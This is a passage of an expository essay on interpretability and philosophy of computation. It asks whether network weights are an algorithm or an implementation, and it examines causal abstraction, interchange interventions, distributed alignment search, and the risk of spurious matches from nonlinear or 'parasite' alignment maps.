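His subconceptual level also passes the hardware test. He lists several ways units differ from neurons. For instance, units have no location in space, and they combine signals by simple addition, while neurons combine them in intricate ways. He adds that we can predict behaviour while ignoring every level below the highest exact one, so it doesn't matter how a machine implements the units.

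Language models are an awkward case for this rule because rounding puts the highest exact level slightly below the weights. But a rounding error differs in kind from the three questions' error at 0.004. A chip that keeps more digits brings the network closer to its tensor description, whereas no chip would make the three questions correct at that value.

The explanation test is harder for Smolensky to pass. In the past-tense network, the designers chose the meanings of the units that encode a verb's sound. One unit might stand for a rounded vowel between a front sound and a back one. Given those meanings, the equations partly explain how the network forms a past tense. The hidden units of a trained network have no such assigned meanings, and Smolensky lists finding the principles behind learned representations as an unsolved problem for his programme. His case for a second algorithmic level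 therefore applies to a language model only to the extent that someone can say what its activations represent.

Fodor and Pylyshyn thought he had exaggerated the novelty of his lower level. Classical theorists of speech and vision had long analysed things into features finer than words, so the existence of such features favours neither side. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't address his claim about which level has the exact laws.

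Smolensky thinks their dilemma applies only to networks in which each unit stands for one whole concept. He borrows Pylyshyn's suggestion that a network's representation of coffee is its representation of a cup with coffee minus that of a cup without coffee. Subtracting the patterns leaves features such as a hot brown liquid, a burnt smell and a liquid that touches porcelain. Starting from a can of coffee would leave a different set. So the pattern for "cup with coffee" has parts, but they are approximate and change with context, unlike the symbol "coffee", which is the same in every sentence. Smolensky thinks the patterns for coffee have enough in common to serve many of the purposes of a fixed symbol.

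If he is right, a network could be structured enough for systematic thought without exactly implementing a classical system. A critic can still ask whether approximate parts explain why thought is systematic or only show how it could be.

The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 1990 that Fodor and Pylyshyn's reasons for denying structure to connectionist representations, if good, would apply to every network, including one that implements a classical system. Yet Fodor and Pylyshyn agree that networks can implement classical systems. He thought they went wrong by underestimating how much distributed representations differ from networks with one unit per concept. Chalmers also trained a network to convert the encoding of an active sentence into the encoding of the matching passive sentence in one transformation, without extracting the words. A classical program would first take the sentence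 apart and then rearrange the words.

*On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists Chalmers's work among several models proposed as answers to the challenge, and says it was generally unclear whether they succeeded. One reason is that the second half of the dilemma depends on what counts as implementing a classical system. If any network that respects the structure of sentences counts, connectionists can't escape the dilemma, but if the network must also store and move separate symbols, Chalmers's network is a real alternative.

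### Where researchers put the weights now

Researchers who apply Marr's levels to modern networks disagree about the weights, partly because they apply the levels to different things. In *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, Hamrick and Mohamed (2020) first apply them to training. One of their examples is DQN (deep Q-network), a program that learned to play Atari video games. Its computational goal is to choose actions that earn the highest score. Its algorithm is Q-learning, a method that estimates how much future reward each action will bring and corrects the estimates during play. The neural network that produces the estimates belongs to the implementation, along with other software choices.

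Hamrick and Mohamed then analyse the network's visual system separately and assign the levels differently. The goal is to turn an image into a compact description of the scene, the algorithm is the convolutional network (a standard design for images), and the implementation is the choice of processors. They mention the weights only as something that might not fit in a processor's memory. They expect readers to dispute their classifications, and think such disputes are useful for exposing people's assumptions.

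Davies and Khakzar (2024) argue in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* that an analysis of training leaves out what a trained network represents and how it does its task. They say we can apply Marr's levels to the trained network itself, but that without some interpretation the result is trivial: the lists of numbers are the representations and the forward pass is the algorithm. They object that we learn nothing we wanted to know from this answer. But a trivial answer can be true, so their objection doesn't show that the forward pass is not an algorithm.

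They also define implementation more broadly than Marr did, as the way a system realises an algorithm in a "physical or software medium". This makes the hardware test less decisive, because if software can be the medium, matrix multiplication may count as implementation even though it runs on any computer.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, put the matrix multiplications at the implementation level, together with the chips that perform them. They say every network has a "straightforward explanation" at this level, which is a trace of its computation on a given input. The calculation that took (1, 0, 0, 0) to 0.01 in the four-input network is one such trace. It amounts to a proof that the network gives that output for that input, but they think a trace usually explains little, because it is long and leaves out the features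 the network has learned.

Their placement fits badly with their own definitions. They follow Marr in describing the implementation level as physical, but they also say that neural networks are abstract objects rather than physical ones. A trace contains no voltages or transistors, so it passes the hardware test. It is also perfectly faithful by their standard, which is how closely an explanation's intermediate values match the network's activations at every layer. It fails only the explanation test, because it is neither short nor illuminating.

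That test has its own weakness, since Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that the best explanation depends on the reader's concepts and purposes. If every name in a sorting program is replaced with random letters, the program becomes much harder to understand but still sorts by the same algorithm. A better test would be whether a description separates what the task depends on from what it doesn't. The scrambled program passes because it contains the necessary steps and little else. The tensor description of the four-input network still fails, because it lists −0.99 like every other weight and doesn't show that −0.5 would work as well on zeros and ones.

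*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) also puts artificial neurons and their weighted connections at the implementation level, along with circuits such as the induction circuit. It studies the algorithmic level mainly through behaviour, as psychologists do. In one experiment it describes, a language model judged how similar pairs of musical notes are. Its ratings, like people's, fell as the notes moved further apart but rose again when they were an octave apart. A spiral that places notes an octave apart close together fits both sets of ratings. Researchers can therefore describe something about how the model represents pitch without referring to its weights.

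This division copies the one between psychology and neuroscience, which makes sense for brains because neurons are physical objects. Ku and colleagues call the corresponding parts of a language model its physical substrate, but an artificial neuron is a number in a calculation that can run on many different chips, so by the hardware test it belongs with the algorithm. Ku and colleagues acknowledge that the two levels are harder to separate in neural networks. They also mention earlier proposals to divide the algorithmic level into algorithms and the architecture that runs them, which would put the tensor operations between the chips and the procedures that researchers look for.

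### Implementation as a relative notion

The three-level scheme may be part of the problem. McClamrock (1991), in *Marr's Three Levels*, thought it promising but misleading. On a common alternative view, a complicated mechanism has many levels, each of which implements the one above. "Implementation" is then a relation between levels, so one description can be the implementation of a higher level and the algorithm for a lower one. This fits Bechtel and Shagrir's view that Marr's levels are kinds of analysis, since we can ask what any layer of a mechanism does, by what procedure and in what medium.

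The four-input network might be described at four levels, with the three questions about pairs at the top. The matrix multiplications implement those questions when the inputs are zeros and ones. The rounded additions implement the matrix multiplications to within a small error, and the transistors implement the rounded additions. Hamrick and Mohamed treat DQN similarly, placing the network below Q-learning and above the processors.

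The relative view explains why people can agree on every fact about how a network operates and still classify its weights differently. People see an implementation when they compare the weights with a higher-level procedure they hope to find, and an algorithm when they compare them with the chip. The drawback is that "implementation" no longer refers specifically to the physical medium, which Marr's third level was meant to describe. Of the four descriptions of the small network, only the one in terms of transistors describes that medium.

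The view also assumes that there is a higher-level procedure for the weights to implement. The three questions work as that procedure if the inputs are zeros and ones, but if the inputs can be any numbers, the weights don't implement the questions by Smolensky's strict standard. Whether a language model's weights are an implementation therefore depends on whether the model carries out some higher-level procedure, and we can't learn that from definitions. If it doesn't, the tensor description is the closest thing it has to an exact algorithm, even if it explains little. Under a looser standard, the weights could implement a procedure that fits them approximately, but then we have to say how close the fit must be and on which inputs.

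## What would show that a network carries out a given algorithm?

The four-input network gives the right answer on all 16 inputs made of zeros and ones, but this is weak evidence that it computes the answers to the three questions about pairs. On these inputs the right answer is "same" exactly when the number of ones is even, so counting the ones would work equally well. So would comparing the first number with the third and the second with the fourth, or looking up the answer in a table of all 16. Testing more kinds of object would rule out these alternatives but leave others, because two procedures can agree on every possible input and still compute different intermediate results.

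Researchers can also examine the network's activations, often by training a probe, a small separate model, to predict some fact from them, such as whether the first pair is equal. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) object in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* that a probe can succeed on activations that don't affect the output. For example, we could add a fifth unit to the first hidden layer of the four-input network, have it count the ones, and set its outgoing weights to zero. A probe would find the count there, though it has no effect on the answer.

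They propose changing the activations instead. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it first adds the first two and stores the sum at a certain place. Run it on 1, 2, 3, but overwrite that place with the activations it has on 4, 5, 6. If the hypothesis is right, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. (Atticus Geiger is also the first author of the later papers that developed this approach, so much of the theory and evidence comes from one group.)

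### Interventions with matching effects

The theory behind this test, causal abstraction, treats the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule for computing its value from other variables. The three-question algorithm has seven variables: four inputs, A₁ to A₄, and three computed values, B₁, B₂ and C. B₁ is 1 if the first pair is equal and 0 if not, B₂ does the same for the second pair, and C is 1, meaning "same", if B₁ equals B₂. The network has 13 variables: four inputs, eight hidden units and an output.

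A hard intervention replaces a variable's rule with a constant. For instance, fixing B₂ at 1 makes the algorithm treat the second pair as equal regardless of the values of A₃ and A₄.

To compare interventions on two models, we need two translations. One, τ, turns the network's values into values of the algorithm's variables. The other, ω, turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues, in the paper that contains the four-input network, call the pair an exact transformation if, for every permitted intervention i,

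τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the network, H is the algorithm, the subscript marks the intervention, and Run gives the final values of all the variables. So intervening on the network and translating the result must give the same values as translating the intervention and running the algorithm with it. Setting the inputs counts as an intervention, so the condition includes ordinary agreement between outputs.

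Constructive abstraction is the special case in which τ groups network variables into non-overlapping sets, one for each variable of the algorithm. Some network variables may belong to no set. In the four-input network, the first two hidden units correspond to B₁ and the next two to B₂. B₁ is 1 if its two units have equal activations. The output corresponds to C, and the units in the second hidden layer belong to no set.

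### An interchange intervention by hand

An interchange intervention takes its new values from a run on another input. Suppose the base input is (0, 0, 0, 0) and the source input is (1, 0, 0, 0). In the base run, all four activations after the first ReLU are 0, the output is 0, and the verdict is "same". In the source run, the activations at that point are (1, 0, 0, 0). Copying the first two of these into the base run changes its activations to (1, 0, 0, 0). The rest of the pass then gives 0.01, as in the earlier calculation for (1, 0, 0, 0), so the verdict changes to "different".

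In the algorithm, B₁ takes its source value of 0, and B₂ keeps its base value of 1. The two values differ, so the algorithm also outputs "different".

This success is not very surprising, because the first two units depend only on the first pair. The swap therefore puts the network in the same state as the input (1, 0, 0, 0) would. In a trained network, each unit usually depends on all the inputs, so a swap can produce a combination of activations that no input would produce.

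The hidden units also have to be grouped correctly. The first hidden unit alone, for example, does not correspond to B₁. With (1, 0, 0, 0) as the base and (0, 1, 0, 0) as the source, the first pair is unequal in both, so the algorithm's verdict should stay "different". But the first unit is 1 on the base and 0 on the source, so swapping it alone leaves every activation at zero, and the network's verdict becomes "same".

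For some procedures, no grouping will work. The rival procedure that compares the first number with the third needs an internal value that differs between (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0). Every hidden unit is zero on both inputs, so the network has no such value and can't be carrying out that procedure, even though the two give the same answers on all 16 inputs.

The theory permits setting units only to values that some input produces. If we forced the first two units to (1, 1), the output would be 0.02 and the verdict "different", although equal activations should mean an equal pair. This doesn't count as a failure, because x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ can't both be positive, so no input produces (1, 1). The result also depends on which inputs are permitted. The network and the three questions give different verdicts on the earlier input with a gap of 0.004, so the questions abstract the network only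 on zeros and ones.

More than one algorithm can pass the test for the same network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* notes that every circuit is an interpretation of itself, though not a useful one. By the same reasoning, the tensor description of the whole network passes, as does the trivial one-step description. Exact transformations can also be chained, as Geiger and colleagues point out in their general account of the theory. An abstraction of an abstraction of the network is therefore also an abstraction of the network, which fits the relative view of implementation.

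### Scoring an imperfect match

Exact matches are rare in trained networks, so researchers report interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm would give. The four-input network has 16 possible inputs, so there are 16 × 16 = 256 combinations of base and source for testing B₁. The correct grouping passes all 256. The grouping that uses only the first unit passes 176 (69%), compared with about half for guessing. The network's ordinary accuracy is 100% under either grouping. It equals the score on the 16 combinations in which the base and source are the same input, because those swaps change nothing.

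This score is one kind of approximate abstraction. In Geiger and colleagues' general definition, the analyst chooses a measure of how well two results agree, a probability for each intervention, and a way to summarise the measurements, such as an average. Interchange-intervention accuracy gives each swap 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they don't, then averages these values. Other theorists have used the worst case instead of the average, which can lead to a very different conclusion.

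A small example appears in Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. A network receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. It computes

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

and answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8. It is right on all four inputs. The proposed algorithm stores each input separately and then checks whether both are 1, so one might match h₁ with the first input and h₂ with the second. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. Replacing the first input's stored value should give "true", since both values are now 1. But h₁ becomes 0.60 and h₂ stays at 0.94, which add up to 1.54, so the answer is "false".

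That is the only failure among the 16 combinations for this variable, so the average is 94%. But h₁ always mixes the two inputs, so the account is wrong despite the high average, and a test on a few random swaps could easily miss the problem.

### Rotating the activations first

The weights rotate the input point (x₁, x₂) by 20 degrees to give the hidden values (h₁, h₂), and rotating these back recovers the inputs exactly. If we rotate back, swap the first coordinate, and then apply the 20-degree rotation again, the hidden values become 0.60 and 1.28. Their sum is 1.88, and the answer is "true", as predicted.

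Geiger and colleagues propose that a network carries out an algorithm only if the algorithm is an abstraction under translation of the network. This means that the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network after some translation, which is a change of coordinates that loses no information. The condition allows for distributed representations of the kind that Smolensky and other connectionists described.

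In a real network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in the 2023 paper, finds one by gradient descent, the method of small corrections also used to train networks. The researcher first proposes an algorithm, a layer to examine, and the number of dimensions for each of the algorithm's variables. The computer then runs many interchange interventions in rotated coordinates and adjusts the rotation to bring the network's outputs closer to the algorithm's predictions. The network's weights and the algorithm stay fixed.

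They tried it on networks that they had trained to judge whether two pairs have the same relation. Each object was a random list of numbers, and the networks were perfectly accurate even on objects they had not met in training. The researchers compared the three questions with two rivals. One rival compares only the first pair before its last step, and the other just passes the identity of the first object to the last step, which does all the work. Both rivals give the right answer on every input, so outputs can't distinguish them from the three questions. The best scores in the first hidden layer, where guessing gives about 0.50, were:

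| Intermediate values in the algorithm | Learned rotation | Search over groups of neurons | Grouping closest to the rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair is equal | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Whether the first pair is equal | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The first two rows don't conflict, since a network that compares both pairs also compares the first. The third row shows that the test can reject an algorithm that always gives the right answer. No grouping of neurons scored nearly as high as the rotation, though the search covered only blocks of neighbouring neurons and missed the grouping that scored 0.73. The scores are somewhat inflated, because they are the best of three attempts and were measured on the same data used to learn the rotation.

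The score could also be high if the part of the layer that seemed to record whether the first pair was equal instead stored the two objects and left the comparison for later. Geiger and colleagues therefore looked for the first object's identity in that part, and scored no better than chance.

The same check had a different result for BERT, an early language model tested on pairs of sentences that differ in one word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies "A man is talking to someone in a car", because a taxi is a car, but a "not" in both sentences can reverse the relation. One algorithm works out how the two words are related, notes any "not", and combines these facts. It scored a perfect 1.00. But the part of the network that seemed to hold the relation between the words could be split into one part for each word, with a score of 0.98. The perfect score therefore showed only that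 this part could play the role of the relation, not that BERT had already worked the relation out.

Geiger and colleagues also searched networks with random weights, which can't do the task. In small networks the search did no better than chance, but its score rose when the hidden layer was far larger than the input. Researchers have since adapted the method to larger models. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaces the manual choice of dimensions with a learned one and applies the method to the language model Alpaca, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses distributed alignment search on Llama. Someone still has to propose an algorithm before searching for its location in the network, a strategy that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls "what-then-where".

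### A circuit with different internal variables

Translations need not be rotations. Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit for the task, with the same four inputs but different internal variables, D₁ and D₂. D₁ is 1 if the first pair is equal. D₂ is the final answer, computed directly from all four inputs. C copies D₂, so D₁ has no effect on C.

A plain interchange intervention shows that this circuit doesn't reach its verdict by answering the three questions. With (0, 0, 0, 0) as the base and (1, 0, 0, 0) as the source, copying D₁ from the source into the base run changes it from 1 to 0, but C stays at 1, so the verdict is still "same". If the circuit used the three questions, the verdict would be "different".

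Now suppose we translate the circuit by setting B₁ = D₁ and letting B₂ be 1 when D₁ equals D₂. This loses no information, because we can recover D₁ and D₂ from B₁ and B₂. On the base, D₁ and D₂ are both 1, so B₁ and B₂ are too. Taking B₁ from the source changes it to 0. Translating B₁ = 0 and B₂ = 1 back gives D₁ = D₂ = 0, so C becomes 0 and the verdict is "different", which matches the three questions. Every other intervention also matches, so the circuit counts as an implementation of the three questions under this translation.

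Many people would object that the translation adds a part of the algorithm that the circuit lacks. In the circuit, the result of the first comparison never reaches the answer. To imitate fixing B₁ at 0, an experimenter has to fix D₁ at 0 and also give D₂ a new rule that makes it 1 only when the second pair is unequal.

Geiger and colleagues are still inclined to count this as implementation, because the translation lets an experimenter control the circuit exactly in the algorithm's terms. They take this view even though they discuss a proof that, with no limits on the translation, almost any network that does a task implements every algorithm for it. They attribute the objection to a separate demand, that an explanation should help predict what a system will do in new cases. If a child really answers the three questions about shapes and faces, we can expect the child to manage arrows too,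 after learning to tell up from down. A translation that doesn't reflect how the system works gives little support for such a prediction.

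## Can any network be matched to any algorithm?

Philosophers met the problem of unlimited translation decades earlier, when they asked what it takes for a physical object to run a program.

### Rocks and walls

Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton, an abstract machine that moves between a fixed number of states. Suppose such a machine alternates between states A and B once a second for six seconds. A rock changes slightly but constantly as heat and light reach it, so its exact physical condition is different in each second. If "A" means any condition the rock was in during the first, third or fifth second, and "B" means any condition it was in during the other three, then the rock goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, just as the machine does.

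John Searle made a looser version of the argument in 1990. He said that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. He concluded that observers assign computation to an object rather than discover it there. If he and Putnam are right, we learn nothing about a network by saying that it runs an algorithm.

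David Chalmers replied in 1996 that Putnam's mapping covers only what the rock happened to do. A machine's rules also determine what it would do from states it never reached, and the mapping doesn't cover what the rock would have done if it had been a degree warmer. But Chalmers found that requiring a mapping to cover such cases is still too weak a test, because an object that contains a reliable clock and a dial with enough settings passes it for any automaton that takes no input.

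His main remedy was to require states with many parts. The state of a chess program consists of thousands of stored values, and a rule updates each one based on certain others. To implement the program, an object needs a separate physical part for each value, and these parts must affect one another as the rules require. A rock has plenty of parts, but there is no reason to expect them to interact this way.

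Constructive abstraction includes both of Chalmers's requirements because it uses interventions and assigns each variable a separate group of units. Its weakness is that researchers allow a change of coordinates before dividing the network into parts, and a complicated enough change can make almost anything count as a part.

### A proof that the test can become empty

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, call the translation an alignment map. They prove that if the map can be any reversible function of a layer's activations, then every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

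- One could list the possible inputs one by one, even if the list never ended. This is true of texts and digital images.
- No two inputs give the same activations at any layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
- The network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own unit, in the right order, with a unit to spare in every layer.
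- The network does the task correctly on every input.

These are fairly mild conditions for a language model. Sutter and colleagues also prove that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random weights almost certainly keeps all its inputs distinct. The four-input network doesn't keep its inputs distinct, which is why swaps could rule out one of the rival procedures for its task.

The earlier network shows how the proof works. It answers "true" only if both its inputs are 1, which it determines by checking whether two hidden values add up to more than 1.8. A strange algorithm for the same task first works out V, whether the inputs differ, and then answers "true" if they don't differ and the first input is 1. This algorithm gives the right answer for all four input combinations, though nothing in the network looks like V.

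Suppose the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) are numbered from 1 to 4, and the map translates the hidden values for each input into that input's number written twice. The hidden values for (1, 0) then become (3, 3). The first copy can stand for V, because an input's number determines whether its two values differ.

With (1, 0) as the base and (0, 0) as the source, replacing the first copy gives (1, 3). The algorithm now has a V from the source, where the inputs don't differ, and a first input of 1 from the base, so it predicts "true". No input produces the pair (1, 3), so we can translate it back into any unused hidden values. We choose (2, 2), whose sum is 4, and the network outputs "true". There are 12 such mixed pairs. If we translate three into hidden values with a sum above 1.8 and the other nine into hidden values with a lower sum, all 16 swaps succeed, and interchange-intervention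 accuracy is 100%.

The general proof repeats this layer by layer. It gives a code to every set of activations that can arise and puts the complete code in every coordinate. No list, even an infinite one, can use up the real numbers, so there are always enough codes and enough spare activations for the mixed codes. To choose the spare activations, the map must already contain the algorithm's answer for every mixture. The map therefore carries out the algorithm, and the network only turns the chosen activations into an output. Sutter and colleagues compare this to extreme overfitting and note that the proof doesn't show that such a map could be learned from examples.

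### Matching networks that can't do the task

They then tried to learn a nonlinear map, using invertible neural networks trained in the same way as the rotations in distributed alignment search. They began with the task of judging whether two pairs have the same relation, which they studied in networks with three layers of 16 units.

With linear maps, the score for the three-question algorithm fell sharply in the third layer, which might suggest that the network no longer used the separate answers about each pair by then. With nonlinear maps, the score was almost perfect in every layer, so it no longer gave evidence about where the network keeps those answers. The most complex map also scored over 80% on networks with random weights, which can't do the task.

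One algorithm, which passes the identity of the first object to its last step, stayed near 50% with every map. The researchers ran 1,280,000 inputs and found no two with the same activations, so the networks had apparently kept this information. When they trained the map on only 1,000 swaps, it scored over 99% on those swaps. With 1,280,000, it never got above 55%, even on the swaps it was trained on. The map was probably too small to learn such a complicated function, so the low score is not clear evidence against the algorithm. Both low and high scores can reflect how powerful the map is.

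The language models came from Pythia, a family released with copies saved at many points in training. Their task was to choose the right name to continue a text. For example, "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar ..." should be followed by "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses its one internal variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then picks the other name.

Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million weights, learned the task, but the nonlinear maps gave perfect scores on randomly initialised models of all four sizes. This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network gets the right answers. The maps did somewhat worse on the two smaller models after training than before, perhaps because those models' activations had become harder to tell apart.

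Simpler maps were more informative. The largest model began to learn the task at about training step 3,000. An eight-layer map scored close to 100% throughout, even before training began, but one- and two-layer maps reached that level only as training went on. A linear map came close only in the fully trained model, and its score rose roughly in line with the model's own performance. The network had changed in a way that made the algorithm easier to match. Even so, the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, which suggests that the linear map, too, was performing part of the computation.

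### Counting the explanations of one small network

Simple maps can also be a problem. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* describes a search for every explanation of some very small networks, using whole units and no rotations. The main example had two hidden layers of three units and learned XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be built from simpler operations in many ways, including "either input, but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

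The researchers first ran each possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted and found 85 that made no errors. They then looked for ways to read each unit as a logical operation, such as "and" or "or", that fitted its activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, or about 45,500 in all.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for groups of units that matched their variables. Both algorithms had perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, and there were 159 different ways to match them to the network, so neither the algorithm nor its location was unique.

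As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and groups of units, and none had exactly one interpretation of its circuits. Training a network to compute several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, though the effect levelled off after four functions. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

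The totals exaggerate the disagreement a little, because they count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations. A network with spare capacity might run the same algorithm in two places. Running a circuit alone also shows only that it could do the task without the other units, and many overlapping circuits can pass that test. But redundancy doesn't explain why two different algorithms matched the same network perfectly.

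Someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not mind if more than one algorithm matches it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* gives the example of classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world differently but make the same predictions. This reply doesn't help those who want to know which steps the network takes.

### Parasite features

*Parasite Features*, a second paper led by Denis Sutter, with Yao and colleagues (2026), shows that linear maps can also give misleading matches. Allowing only linear maps, the natural response to the theorem, therefore does not rule these out.

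Suppose a language model writes "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one, and moving the activations at some layer in a certain direction changes the verb from singular to plural. Suppose we then add a unit to that layer whose value is −1 if the subject is a man and 1 if it is a woman. If the unit has no outgoing weights, it can't affect the model's behavior.

Suppose the activations have a value of −0.5 in the number direction for any singular subject, and the model chooses "are" when this value is above zero. With the gender value first, "The man next to the counter" gives (−1, −0.5), and "The woman next to the counter" gives (1, −0.5). Rotating by 45 degrees gives a new coordinate that runs diagonally between the two directions. The sentences differ by (2, 0), and the part of this difference along the diagonal is (1, 1). Swapping the diagonal coordinate from the woman's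 sentence into the man's adds (1, 1) to (−1, −0.5), which gives (0, 0.5). The number value is now above zero, so the model writes "are".

The map reads the gender from a unit the model doesn't use and writes the result into a direction the model uses for something else. As a result, the usual test wrongly shows that the model has a variable that makes verbs plural when the subject is a woman. Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. They prove that a linear map can create one whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another controls the output. A rotation can too, but the inputs must be further apart, because a rotation can't magnify the difference between them.

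Real models don't need the extra unit, since they already contain directions that separate men from women. In the first case study, the researchers looked for the same absurd rule in existing language models, using only test sentences with singular subjects. Their maps applied a rotation and then a linear change to just two coordinates. In Pythia-1B, these maps controlled the verb more strongly than rotations did. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best map multiplied the odds of the verb form the rule predicts by about 17, while the best rotation multiplied them by about 8. In GPT-2 Medium, both figures were around 12, so rotations may have found parasites there too.

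The second case study concerns a rule that, unlike the previous one, people have seriously proposed. When people add 27 and 64 on paper, they add the last digits to get 11 and carry the one. The hypothesis was that Llama 3.1-8B has an internal variable for the carry. If so, replacing its value during 27 + 64 with its value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Searches using rotations had failed to find such a variable, but searches using the slightly more flexible maps succeeded at layer 20.

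Two further results suggest that this success was spurious. Deleting the two dimensions the map had found lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. This isn't conclusive, because models can sometimes make up for a missing part. The researchers then trained maps to use the same carry information to change the answer by a number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. If the number is 7, for example, removing the carry should turn 91 into 84, which makes no sense as arithmetic. All of these maps were at least 96.6% accurate.

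The model might still have a carry variable, perhaps stored nonlinearly. But the high score for changes of 10 is poor evidence for it when changes of 7 score about as well.

### Limiting the maps

Parasite features weaken the case for linear maps, but linear maps still exclude the lookup table used in the theorem, and in Pythia they did best on the trained model. Their other drawback is that some networks may store information nonlinearly, and a linear map would then miss an algorithm that is really there. Researchers who want to find out how a network stores information also can't start by assuming that it does so linearly.

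Another option is to allow any map but penalise complicated ones. Researchers had a similar debate about probes, which can also succeed by learning a task themselves. They suggested checking how easily a probe memorises arbitrary labels, reporting its accuracy at each level of complexity, or counting the bits needed to describe it. None of these became the standard. Sutter and colleagues (2025) likewise see no principled way to decide how much extra complexity to accept in an alignment map for a given gain in accuracy.

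A penalty would work well against the random Pythia models, which needed deep maps, but it would do little about the spurious carry variable, because the map for that variable differed from a rotation in only two of the model's several thousand coordinates.

### Asking what the parts represent

Some philosophers think a system computes only if its internal states represent something. Fodor and Pylyshyn used a similar condition to decide which levels matter to psychology. Under such a condition, we could match part of a network to "the first pair is equal" only if that part represented that fact.

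This helps only if representing a fact means more than carrying information about it. The inert unit carries perfect information about gender. In the theorem's construction, every coordinate carries complete information about the input, so by that standard each would count as representing any variable. A better condition also requires the network to use the information in the way the algorithm specifies. But interchange interventions were supposed to show how a network uses its information, so this requirement brings back the original problem.

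### Predicting new cases

Geiger, Harding and Icard can accept that a network easily counts as implementing an algorithm because they also require an explanation to predict new cases. The Pythia experiments offer some support for this requirement. In the main tests, the sentences used to score a map were new, but their names had also appeared in the map's training data. When Sutter and colleagues tested the maps on entirely different names, even complex maps failed on the randomly initialised model. On the trained model, a nonlinear map was still perfect and a linear one did reasonably well. Apparently the maps for the random model had learned facts about particular names, while the trained model contained something more general for a map to find.

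But this check can't catch every parasite. In another experiment from *Parasite Features*, Llama read sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" and judged whether the sentiment was positive or negative. The researchers trained a map to control the judgment through the topic (food or entertainment), which should be irrelevant, and tested it on nouns and adjectives absent from its training. Swapping the topic still made the intended word 37 times more likely relative to the other, on average.

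Geiger and colleagues' requirement is broader, because it covers how the system behaves without swaps as well as with them. A model that followed the rule that women take plural verbs would write "The woman next to the counter are", but competent models don't. A model that followed the algorithm for choosing names would get the right name every time, but a random model gets it right only by chance. We can therefore reject both explanations without looking inside the network.

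The carry variable is harder to reject because the algorithm that contains it gets every sum right, and the model gets nearly every sum right. Only the deletions and the nonsensical rules for changing the answer cast doubt on it. An interchange score means little until we compare it with the score for an algorithm that the network can't be running, using the same kind of map and the same amount of training.

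## Do small, fully analysed networks contain one algorithm?

Researchers have the best chance of finding a definite algorithm in very small networks, because they can test every possible input and study every weight. The task they have analysed most is modular addition, or clock arithmetic, in which 10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour clock.

### Adding angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised those pairs but became nearly perfect on the others only much later, a delay known as grokking.

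From the trained weights they concluded that the network turns numbers into angles and adds the angles. If w is the angle between neighbouring hours, the number a becomes the point (cos wa, sin wa) on a circle. The angle-addition formulas then combine the two inputs:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb
sin w(a + b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

Every possible answer c gets the score

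cos w(a + b − c) = cos w(a + b) · cos wc + sin w(a + b) · sin wc

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

On a 12-hour clock, w is 30°. The number 10 becomes 300°, or the point (0.5, −0.866), and 3 becomes 90°, or (0, 1). The formulas give a cosine of 0.5 × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866 and a sine of (−0.866) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The answer 1 is at 30°, so its score is 0.866 × 0.866 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1. Its neighbours 0 and 2 each score 0.866. Subtracting 12 doesn't need a separate step, because 390° and 30° are the same point on the circle.

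On a single circle with 113 hours, the closest wrong answers would score 0.998, and a little noise could change the result. The network uses five circles, on which consecutive numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 hours apart. If all five counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and the next number up would score about −2.

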